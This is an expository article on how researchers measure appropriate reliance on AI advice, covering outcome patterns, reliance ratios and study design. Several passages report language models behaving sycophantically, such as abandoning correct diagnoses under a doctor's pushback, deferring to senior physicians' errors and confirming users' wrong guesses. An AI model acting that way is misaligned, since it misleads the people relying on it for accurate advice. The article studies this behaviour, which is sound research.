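# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice when a person has already made a judgment

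## The three-step decision and its eight possible outcomes

Many people now make decisions with advice from an AI system. A doctor may see an algorithm's reading of a breast scan before signing the report, and a loan officer may see a model's assessment of an applicant. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers have developed several measures of how well people do this, and the best known look at cases where the person and the AI disagree.

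Sometimes the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. In a study by Rosenbacke, physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. When a physician had settled on a wrong diagnosis and the AI gave the same one, almost nobody changed their mind. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The AI may have discouraged the physicians from reconsidering when it would have helped, or they may have kept their answers even without the AI, and the final decisions look the same either way. Three standard measures (switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance) leave these cases out because they score only disagreements.

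### Judging, taking advice, deciding again

Psychologists study advice between people with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor supplies the advice. The judge answers, receives the advice, and answers again, free to keep or change the earlier answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses an AI as the advisor. Its 200 participants each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake and rated their own confidence. Then they saw the AI's classification and could revise both. The *first judgment* is the answer a person records before seeing any AI advice on the case.

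Unless participants make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether the advice influenced their final answer. A participant who ends up agreeing with a correct AI may have recognised good advice or may have already known the answer. Schemmer and colleagues add that when both end up wrong, it matters ethically whether the AI convinced the person of the error or the person would have made it alone.

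A large part of the agreement between a person's final decision and the AI's advice can be coincidental. Suppose a clinician and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of cases before the clinician sees any advice (0.8 × 0.8 where both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 where both are wrong). In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) examined four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the paper's influence index, which subtracts agreement before the advice from agreement after it, was at most 0.27, for X-rays.

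Researchers have used the procedure in quite different settings. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which a team of up to three players agreed on a guess, saw suggestions, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, replaced the one-line suggestion with a conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and updated their answers.

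Recording the guess first prevents researchers from crediting the AI with answers people already had. Gor and colleagues write that it isolates the causal effect of the AI, which is a little strong, since people sometimes change an answer merely because somebody asks them twice.

### Confirmation and sycophancy

A *confirmation* is AI advice that matches the person's first judgment. When that judgment is wrong, the advice is a *false confirmation*, a term that Rosbach and colleagues take from Rosenbacke. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) define it in nearly those terms in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, while Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also include flattery and helping the user save face. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers.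 People can prefer an answer that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful, so this training can reward agreement itself.

Many false confirmations do not prove that an AI is sycophantic. Confirmation describes a single piece of advice, while sycophancy is a pattern across many. An AI that has never seen the person's first judgment will still confirm some errors, because some cases mislead both people and AI. A sycophantic AI confirms correct judgments as well as wrong ones.

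An answer that changes with the user's opinion suggests that the model is giving way to the user. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with known answers, while a user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The model's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The model and the questions were the same, so the 22-point gap reflects how readily the model gave way.

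An AI can also support a wrong idea without stating an answer. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. If someone proposed "increases by 2", an AI instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, which fits both rules and so doesn't help the person tell them apart. People did about as badly with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot that had no instructions to agree. Of its users, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers. The scoring described below doesn't cover such cases, because 8-10-12 can't be marked as a right or wrong answer.

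### The eight outcome patterns and their names

When the AI gives a definite answer, each of the three steps is right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. An *outcome pattern* records the first judgment, AI advice and final decision as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Conversations from Jones and colleagues illustrate two of these patterns. One participant keeps an incorrect answer despite the AI's correct explanation (010). Another starts with the correct answer but switches to an incorrect one after incorrect AI advice (100).

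Researchers have given these patterns three sets of names. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) presents the sets side by side, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares them in a review of 22 experimental studies.

| Pattern | First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
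|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | (none) | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | (none) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
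| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | Under-reliance | (none) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | right | right | right | Appropriate reliance | (none) | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional labels depend only on the last two digits. A wrong final decision after wrong advice is over-reliance, a wrong one after right advice is under-reliance, and any right final decision is appropriate reliance. Because the labels leave out the first judgment, they do not distinguish a person whom the AI corrected (011) from one who needed no help (111).

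The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who name only the four patterns in which the first judgment and the advice differ in correctness. They exclude confirmations, mainly because nobody can observe whether a person who agreed with the AI throughout was relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) keeps these four outcomes for the same reason.

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view, which concerns the power a technology exerts over its user's decisions, for better or worse. It gives every pattern a label. The last digit determines whether the label is "beneficial" or "detrimental", and the rest of the label describes where the person ended up relative to the AI. The labels can sound odd, since an error that the AI corrected (011) is called "beneficial over-reliance" even though a designer would hope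 for this outcome.

Two studies of identical behaviour could report different rates of "over-reliance" because the term has several definitions. In the traditional scheme it covers 000 and 100. Schemmer and colleagues use it for 100 alone, and in the dominance scheme it appears in the names of both 100 and 011. Raees and Papangelis use it inconsistently. Their comparison of the schemes puts 000 under over-reliance, but the formula in their appendix counts only right first judgments that turned wrong.

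### What 000 can hide

The physicians whose wrong diagnosis matched the AI's belong in 000, the pattern on which the three schemes differ most. The traditional label, over-reliance, implies that the person relied on the AI, which the three digits cannot establish. The appropriateness view has no label for this pattern, which avoids the unsupported claim but leaves the error out of the count. The dominance view counts the error as "detrimental reliance", a label that also implies reliance. Campagner and colleagues go further and link the pattern to automation complacency, meaning lax checking of a machine's output. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the digits would be the same if the person had checked carefully and still been wrong.

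This analysis gets harder when a question has more than two possible answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out its framework for yes-or-no questions, where the true answer and the right-or-wrong marks are enough to reconstruct what everyone answered. These questions have only one wrong answer, so 000 always means that the person and the AI both gave it.

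With four options, three of them wrong, a wrong first judgment and wrong advice can combine in nine ways. They match in three of these and disagree in the other six. A disagreement at least gives the person a reason to look again, which a false confirmation does not, yet both cases get the same code if the person's final answer is wrong.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gave language models a physician's incorrect answer and sorted their replies into three groups: correcting the answer, adopting it ("follow-wrong"), or choosing another wrong option ("other-wrong"). Correction was the most common result, but the models were more likely to adopt an error from a more senior physician. Recording the advice only as wrong would combine the last two groups and hide the evidence that the models deferred to rank.

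The code 000 also doesn't show what the person did. Someone who hears a different wrong answer may keep their own, move to the AI's, or settle on another wrong one. Moving to the AI's answer is reliance in the plainest sense, but the appropriateness view has no category for it. The code 001 is ambiguous too. In the tournaments of Gor and colleagues, teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AI had it at first, and the code alone doesn't show whether the AI's wrong suggestion helped the team abandon its first answer.

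Numerical estimates fit the codes least well. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Almost every estimate is a little off, so researchers can apply the codes only after deciding how large an error counts as wrong and how close two estimates must be to count as agreement.

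### How common each view and measure is

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work from 2018 onwards and narrowed 729 results to 22 studies. Ten use the traditional view, ten use the appropriateness view and two use the dominance view. The even split between the first two is recent, because the appropriateness view dates only from 2023 and many of the traditional studies are older. The measures are spread more widely across the studies, because most studies report several.

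| Measure | Studies (of 22) | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | Share of final decisions that are right |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Following wrong advice (definitions vary) |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Moving from a wrong first judgment to correct advice |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Keeping a right first judgment against wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Rejecting correct advice |
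| Agreement fraction | 8 | Share of final decisions that match the AI |
| Switch fraction | 8 | Moving to the AI's answer after disagreeing |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Share of right decisions among initial disagreements |

The number of studies using switch fraction is uncertain, since the review's appendix lists seven and its main text gives eight. Raees and Papangelis also left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those simpler measures are probably more common in the wider literature than in this table, and relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are probably less common.

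Ten of the 22 studies include tasks with more than two options, where 000 can cover cases in which the person and the AI chose different wrong answers. In 20 studies, people decide both before and after the advice, so most of these researchers already have the first judgments they need to count false confirmations, even where their measures don't count them.

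## Recording the first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision

Most studies already ask for a first judgment, but the form of the question limits which measures researchers can calculate. Researchers also have to decide whether to show the AI that judgment, how to code the AI's reply, and which cases to use. They need to settle all of this before collecting data because they can't recover unrecorded answers later.

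### What to ask for first

Recording the first judgment as a full answer, in the same format as the AI's advice and the final decision, gives researchers the most options for measuring reliance. They can compare the three answers directly and mark each one right or wrong. Switch fraction requires only the comparison, while relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also require marking the answers.

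A leaning is a choice of direction without a full answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 economic tasks. In one task, a person had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. Before any chat with an AI, participants picked either "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They named a sum only at the end. Among people who decided without a chat, those who leaned towards a higher figure chose significantly higher figures in 29 of the 30 tasks.

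Conlon and Schwardmann used leanings to measure whether advice drew people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Relative AI reliance can't be calculated from leanings, because they don't record the person's exact first answer. Someone estimating a tax bill may rightly lean towards a high figure but have the wrong figure in mind. If they give the correct figure after a chat with the AI, we can't tell whether the AI corrected an error. Stating a leaning probably commits people less than giving a full answer, which may be a reason to prefer it when the final decision matters more than measuring reliance.

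Rankings record more detail than single answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. The researchers could see which of a person's wrong items the AI repeated, and whether it put them in the same positions. But hardly any ranking is exactly right, so measuring relative AI reliance requires either a cut-off for "right" or item-by-item scoring. Item-by-item scoring counts a correction when the person lists a wrong item, the AI leaves it out and the person then drops it.

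For numerical estimates, many researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. It is undefined when those estimates are identical, so it too leaves out cases where the AI confirms the person's first estimate.

A confidence rating is easy to add to any of these. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked people whether a skin image showed cancer and how sure they were, both before and after the AI's suggestion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the same procedure with a seven-point scale. A change in confidence can reveal that the AI influenced someone even if their answer stayed the same. This matters most for confirmations, where the AI gives the same answer as the person, because they have no different answer to switch to but can still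 become more certain.

| First judgment | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Switch fraction, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, all eight outcome patterns | Seeing influence that leaves the answer unchanged |
| Leaning | Whether advice moves people with or against their leaning | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance |
| Ranking or list | Overlap with the AI, and which errors the AI repeats | Right-or-wrong measures, unless researchers add a cut-off or score each item |
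| Number | Weight of advice | Right-or-wrong measures without a cut-off |
| Full answer with confidence | Everything a full answer permits, plus changes in certainty | Little, at the price of one more question |

Some people have no first judgment to record. In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to judge, and they did so less often when AI advice was present, even with money at stake for accuracy. If a form requires an answer, some people who would have declined will guess, and replacing a guess is less of an achievement than correcting a belief. Allowing "I don't know" avoids this but produces first judgments that are neither right nor wrong. For the reliance measures, requiring an answer with a confidence rating is the better compromise, since very low confidence identifies the likely guesses.

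With default answers, the record can also include judgments that nobody made. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, every possible finding on an X-ray started at "no" and 0% likelihood. A radiologist who overlooked an item therefore left the same record as one who considered it and ruled it out. Requiring a click for each answer avoids this, but means at least 33 clicks per image, one for each finding.

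### Whether asking first changes the decision

Committing to an answer might make people defend it or think harder. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by giving 19 radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's assessment.

Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when radiologists saw the AI from the start and 89% when they judged first. Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, which narrowed the gap. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time, against 65% for the second. Accuracy hardly differed (91% and 90%). On the findings with the most reliable expert labels, the first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against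 66%).

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. In 65 of these changes, they switched to the AI's answer, which is about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it. Because they had already finished their review, this low switch fraction would probably understate the AI's influence on radiologists who see its flags from the start.

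*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI was wrong, people in these three conditions chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people without AI. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same in the three conditions (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). The three conditions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two.

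In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's analysis of a case before or after giving their own. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did. The trial was large enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a three-point one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. But when doctors went first, the AI also received their answers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of showing it to the AI.

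These experiments suggest that asking people for their own judgment first makes them follow the AI somewhat less, whether it is right or wrong, with little effect on overall accuracy. Knowing what people thought beforehand is worth this modest change in behavior. If people in the real workflow see the advice from the start, researchers should add a group that does too. This group will have no first judgments from which to calculate reliance, so researchers should compare the groups on final accuracy.

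Every group, including the control group, should answer the same first question. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chose how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person stated a preference beforehand, while the control group decided straight away, so any comparison with that control group mixes the effect of stating a preference with the effect of the advice. A control group that gives a first judgment and then reconsiders it without AI avoids this problem.

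On the second screen, showing the first answer but leaving the new one blank seems safest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants saw the question again with their first choice already filled in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants saw a reminder of how they had first classified an aircraft. A reminder keeps people who have forgotten their first answer from changing it by accident. A filled-in answer also makes keeping it the easiest option, which could raise self-reliance for reasons unrelated to the advice.

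### Whether the AI sees the first judgment

An AI gives *blind advice* when it does not know the first judgment and *informed advice* when it does. Telling an AI to ignore the first judgment does not make its advice blind. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In the 58 consultations they later examined, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

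Blind advice is an independent second opinion, because the user's errors cannot influence it. Informed advice is closer to how people use chatbots, and the user may contribute something useful. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026) tested both on 61 published medical cases, using 21 configurations of eight models. Adding an expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list of diagnoses included the correct one. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and substituted poor next steps, the share fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

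Researchers should also log blind advice from the same model on the same case, whichever version participants see. Without it, they cannot tell whether the AI agreed because of the user or would have given that answer anyway. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, models that saw only the case listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs. This rose to 93.5% when models also saw the expert's reasoning, so only the increase of about 28 points reflects the expert's influence.

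One blind answer per case is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times in each condition. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 4 of 20 blind runs, and in 13 of 20 runs after a user proposes it. The proposal has raised the chance of that answer by 45 percentage points, but a single run of each kind could easily have shown no change or a complete reversal.

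The extra cost is small because blind advice does not depend on the participant. Running 50 cases 20 times each takes 1,000 runs, whether the study has 30 participants or 3,000. The model version, instructions and settings must match those used to produce the advice that people see. In GPT-5, for instance, misleading input lowered scores by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

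Conlon and Schwardmann used a different comparison, which also works for questions with no correct answer. For each of their 30 tasks, they wrote two standard opening messages that differed only in the user's leaning, and compared the replies. Standard messages also let them send the same 60 messages to 54 other models. Because neither message is neutral, the method measures the total difference between the replies to the two leanings, but not how far either leaning moves the model from its blind answer.

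The AI's advice may shift after it sees the user's message because of sycophancy or because the message contains new facts. For example, a doctor may mention a fact that the case description left out, and a good advisor should use it. Researchers can separate the two influences by running the model again with the added facts but without the user's answer.

### Coding a conversation as one piece of advice

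When an interface displays a single suggestion, that suggestion is the advice. A conversation may contain several answers or none, and the AI may change its answer. Researchers need to write rules for what counts as the advice in these cases before they look at the results.

Researchers should code both the first and the last answer the AI recommends, because the two can conflict. Lopez and colleagues had models choose a diagnosis and then presented a doctor's argument for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97.0% of runs, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so in 5.6% to 7.3%. The last answer is the better choice for the middle digit of the outcome pattern, because it is the advice people have when they decide. The first shows what the AI recommended before the person argued back.

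If the AI hedges but names one answer as most likely, coders can record that answer and mark it as hedged. If it lists possibilities without favouring any, recording "no definite advice" is more accurate than guessing which answer to record. The "No advice available" messages in the abstention study also need their own code, because counting them as wrong advice would credit anyone who kept a right answer with resisting an error the AI never made.

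Numerical confidence scores can cause the same difficulty. The AI in the X-ray study flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw its assessment from the start marked 48% of findings just above that threshold as present, compared with 20% of those just below it. Two nearly identical scores can count as opposite advice, so the record should include the AI's confidence score as well as whether it flagged the finding.

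The AI may also give more answers than the person does. Everett and colleagues asked doctors for three diagnoses and three next steps, but their AI gave five diagnoses and seven steps. They scored only its top three diagnoses and first three steps, although they had not told the AI to order the steps by importance. It is simpler to instruct the AI to give the same number of answers as the person.

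When a study has hundreds of conversations, a second model can do most of the coding. Koyuturk and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each transcript and extract the ranking that the assistant finally recommended, then checked a random 10% by hand and found no systematic errors. With 60 participants and four tasks each, a 10% sample is about 24 conversations. Even if all 24 codes were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, so a larger check would be worthwhile.

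Conlon and Schwardmann coded arguments instead of answers. They listed 201 possible considerations, such as boredom as a reason to do less paid work, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which appeared in each of about 10,000 conversations. Human ratings of a random subset correlated strongly with the model's. This method captures one-sided advice that never states an answer, but it can't be used to fill in the middle digit of an outcome pattern, which records whether the AI's advice was correct.

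Another option is to ask the AI for one final answer. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to select a single final diagnosis, and a second model then identified the choice. In a study with people, this question would change the conversation if participants saw it, and would produce advice they never received if they didn't. It is therefore better to base the outcome pattern on advice extracted from the transcript.

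Human checks should concentrate on hedged and changing advice, where a model is most likely to miscode. At least two people should code some of the same conversations, without seeing the correct answer or the final decision. Lopez and colleagues similarly had two clinicians rate how harmful certain recommendations were. The clinicians agreed on 78.1% of 114 items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.716. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers used the more severe rating.

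### Choosing the cases

An ordinary sample of cases will include too few errors by an accurate AI to measure how people respond to wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, people are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 400 decisions, the AI will be wrong about 20 times. People's first judgments will be right in about 16 of those cases, and only those 16 can be used to measure relative self-reliance. Both will be wrong in the other four, so there will be even fewer false confirmations.

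Many researchers therefore oversample AI errors. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI and made it wrong on three of every 12 scored questions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the researchers chose which recommendations would be accurate and which inaccurate, across five easier and five harder aircraft. Simulation lets researchers control the number and kind of errors. Raees and Papangelis found simulated AI in 7 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

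However, invented errors planted at random will often miss the cases that mislead both people and AI, and so produce too few false confirmations. Researchers can avoid this by selecting cases that a real model got wrong, but there may be too few of them. Cao and colleagues used a real model on 15 skin images, three of them cancerous. The model was wrong on three images but missed only one cancer, so no participant could face that kind of error more than once. Participants may also come to trust an AI less than they would in ordinary use if it gets one in four questions wrong.

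Fogliato and colleagues instead oversampled difficult cases, choosing X-rays on which earlier experts had disagreed most. Advice can influence people more on such cases, but the correct answer is also less certain. They counted a finding as present if at least half of the earlier radiologists had marked it, so some diagnoses scored as wrong may have been defensible. Storing the level of expert agreement lets analysts check whether their results depend on the doubtful cases.

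Cases should also be new to the AI. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on their published cases, which could make blind advice look better than it would be on new patients. Everett and colleagues used case descriptions that had not been publicly released.

A good sample combines cases drawn at random from ordinary work with extra cases on which the AI fails. The extra cases make AI errors look more common than they are, so each record should include the probability of selecting that case. Analysts can then weight the results to reflect ordinary work.

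### The trial record

Each record should cover one person's decision on one case. It should store the actual answers as well as whether they were right, because two wrong answers may differ. Software can then calculate the outcome pattern and check for a confirmation. In the invented example below, a doctor mistakes gout for a skin infection, and the AI agrees after seeing the doctor's answer.

| Field | Invented example |
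|---|---|
| Person, and position of the trial in the session | Doctor 12, 7th case |
| Case, and its probability of selection | Case 31, 0.20 |
| Correct answer, and how many experts agreed | Gout, 9 of 10 |
| Condition (advice after judging, advice from the start, or no AI) | Advice after judging |
| First judgment, with confidence | Skin infection, 60% |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Version name, full instructions, reasoning level |
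| Blind advice, all runs | Gout 14, skin infection 4, joint infection 2 |
| Whether the AI saw the first judgment | Yes |
| Advice as the person saw it | Full transcript |
| First and last coded advice, with any hedge or stated confidence | Skin infection both times, not hedged |
| Who or what coded the advice, and whether a person checked it | Model coder, checked |
| Final decision, with confidence | Skin infection, 85% |
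| Time before and after the advice | 140 seconds, 35 seconds |

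## Calculating switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Every measure of reliance divides one count of decisions by another, based on the recorded first judgment, advice and final decision. Published versions of a measure differ mostly in the denominator, because researchers sometimes use the same name for fractions of different sets of decisions.

In an invented example, people make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with help from Advisor A, an AI that gives blind advice. Their first judgments are right in 600 cases and wrong in 400. Advisor A is right in 450 of the 600 and 300 of the 400, or 75% of each group. A *correction* is right advice that contradicts a wrong first judgment, and people accept 180 of the 300 corrections. A *wrong contradiction* is wrong advice that contradicts a right first judgment, and people resist 105 of the 150 wrong contradictions. Nobody changes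 an answer that Advisor A has confirmed.

| Pattern | What happens | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both are wrong and the person keeps the answer | 100 |
| 001 | Both are wrong and the person ends up right | 0 |
| 010 | The person rejects a correction | 120 |
| 011 | The person accepts a correction | 180 |
| 100 | The person gives in to a wrong contradiction | 45 |
| 101 | The person resists a wrong contradiction | 105 |
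| 110 | Both are right and the person ends up wrong | 0 |
| 111 | Both are right and the person keeps the answer | 450 |

Final accuracy is 73.5% (450 + 180 + 105 = 735 correct decisions), up from 60% before the advice. The person and the AI disagree in 450 of the 1,000 decisions.

### Five ratios and what they separate

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four options and scored their reliance on an AI's advice with five ratios. For yes-or-no questions, the same ratios can be written in terms of outcome patterns as follows.

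| Measure | In words | Patterns | Advisor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | (000 + 011 + 100 + 111) / all | 775/1,000 = 0.775 |
| Switch fraction | Moves to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | (011 + 100) / (010 + 011 + 100 + 101) | 225/450 = 0.50 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions, out of all disagreements | (011 + 101) / (010 + 011 + 100 + 101) | 285/450 = 0.63 |
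| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Corrections accepted, out of all corrections | 011 / (011 + 010) | 180/300 = 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Wrong contradictions resisted, out of all wrong contradictions | 101 / (101 + 100) | 105/150 = 0.70 |

The agreement fraction is the least informative of the five measures. People's final decisions match Advisor A's advice in 77.5% of cases, but their initial judgments already matched it in 55%.

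Switch fraction removes that overlap by counting only disagreements, but it still mixes helpful switches with harmful ones. Suppose another group accepted only 120 of Advisor A's 300 corrections and followed 105 of its 150 wrong contradictions. They would also switch 225 times, so their switch fraction and agreement fraction would match the first group's, but their final accuracy would be 61.5% instead of 73.5%.

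Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had 117 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI's prediction. About half of them first received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement fraction or switch fraction, but the people who had received feedback rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. If the study had reported only switch fraction, it would have shown no significant effect of the feedback.

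Campagner and colleagues treat their "deference strength" as another name for switch fraction, but they divide the number of switches by the number of times advice was given. For Advisor A, that gives 225/1,000, or 0.225, less than half the usual figure. Their deference strength of 0.07 across four diagnostic studies is therefore not comparable with the switch fraction of 0.453 that He and colleagues report.

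Accuracy with initial disagreement separates good outcomes from bad ones. Ma and colleagues prefer it to the traditional over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that ends in a wrong decision, because it depends less on people's own skill at the task. With Advisor A, the over-reliance rate is 145/250, or 58%, but in 100 of those 145 errors people already had the wrong answer before the advice. But accuracy with initial disagreement gives high scores to people who blindly follow a good AI. Someone who always followed Advisor A would score 300/450, or 0.67, higher than the 0.63 of people who tried to judge each piece of advice.

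RAIR and RSR make that strategy visible, because always following the AI gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and never following it gives the reverse. The two ratios need to be read together. People who switched on the toss of a coin would score 0.5 on both. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, they accept both equally often and the ratios add up to 1. With Advisor A they add up to 1.3, because people accept 60% of corrections (a RAIR of 0.6) and only 30% of wrong contradictions (an RSR of 0.7). For yes-or-no questions, switch fraction is a weighted average of those two acceptance rates. Corrections make up two-thirds of the disagreements, so it is two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 30%, which comes to 50%.

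Neither ratio shows whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues show that they do so only if the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice in more cases than they keep a wrong answer against right advice. With Advisor A, these numbers are 105 and 120, so people get 15 fewer decisions right than the 750 the AI gets right alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so the example does not qualify, although its ratios are respectable. They call the pair of ratios "appropriateness of reliance", which Campagner and colleagues wrongly describe as a score that can only be 0 or 1.

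### The hotel review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues used the two ratios to test whether explanations help people rely on an AI appropriately. One group of 100 people saw only the AI's verdict on each hotel review, and another group of 99 also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. These numbers exclude one participant who failed a check. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half. Participants did not know this. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback on the 16 reviews.

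| Group | RAIR | RSR | First accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised RAIR by about nine points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). RSR fell by about two points, which could easily be chance. After the advice, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in one group and rose by 2.5 in the other, and these changes differed significantly (p = 0.02). Neither group did significantly better with the AI than without it.

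Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because without explanations people accepted 29.6% of corrections and 28.1% of wrong contradictions, so they were almost equally likely to change their minds whether the AI was right or wrong. They resisted most wrong advice because they tended to keep their first answer whatever the AI advised. With highlighting, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%. That gap of about eight points is roughly twice its standard error, if the errors in the two ratios are independent, so highlighting may have helped people a little to tell right advice from wrong. They also argue that people did not merely follow the AI more often, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR did fall slightly, which is consistent with people following the AI more often, and an experiment of this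 size could miss a real fall that small.

The first group's accuracy fell partly because of which reviews were chosen. The number of corrections minus wrong contradictions always equals the AI's right answers minus the person's right first judgments. Here the AI scored 50% and people 55.5%, so there were 5.5 more wrong contradictions than corrections per 100 decisions. If people had accepted corrections and wrong contradictions at the rates they did here, but from an AI that was right 86% of the time and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points. RAIR and RSR carry over to a different mix of cases better than a change in accuracy does, though people may behave differently with an AI they see fail less often.

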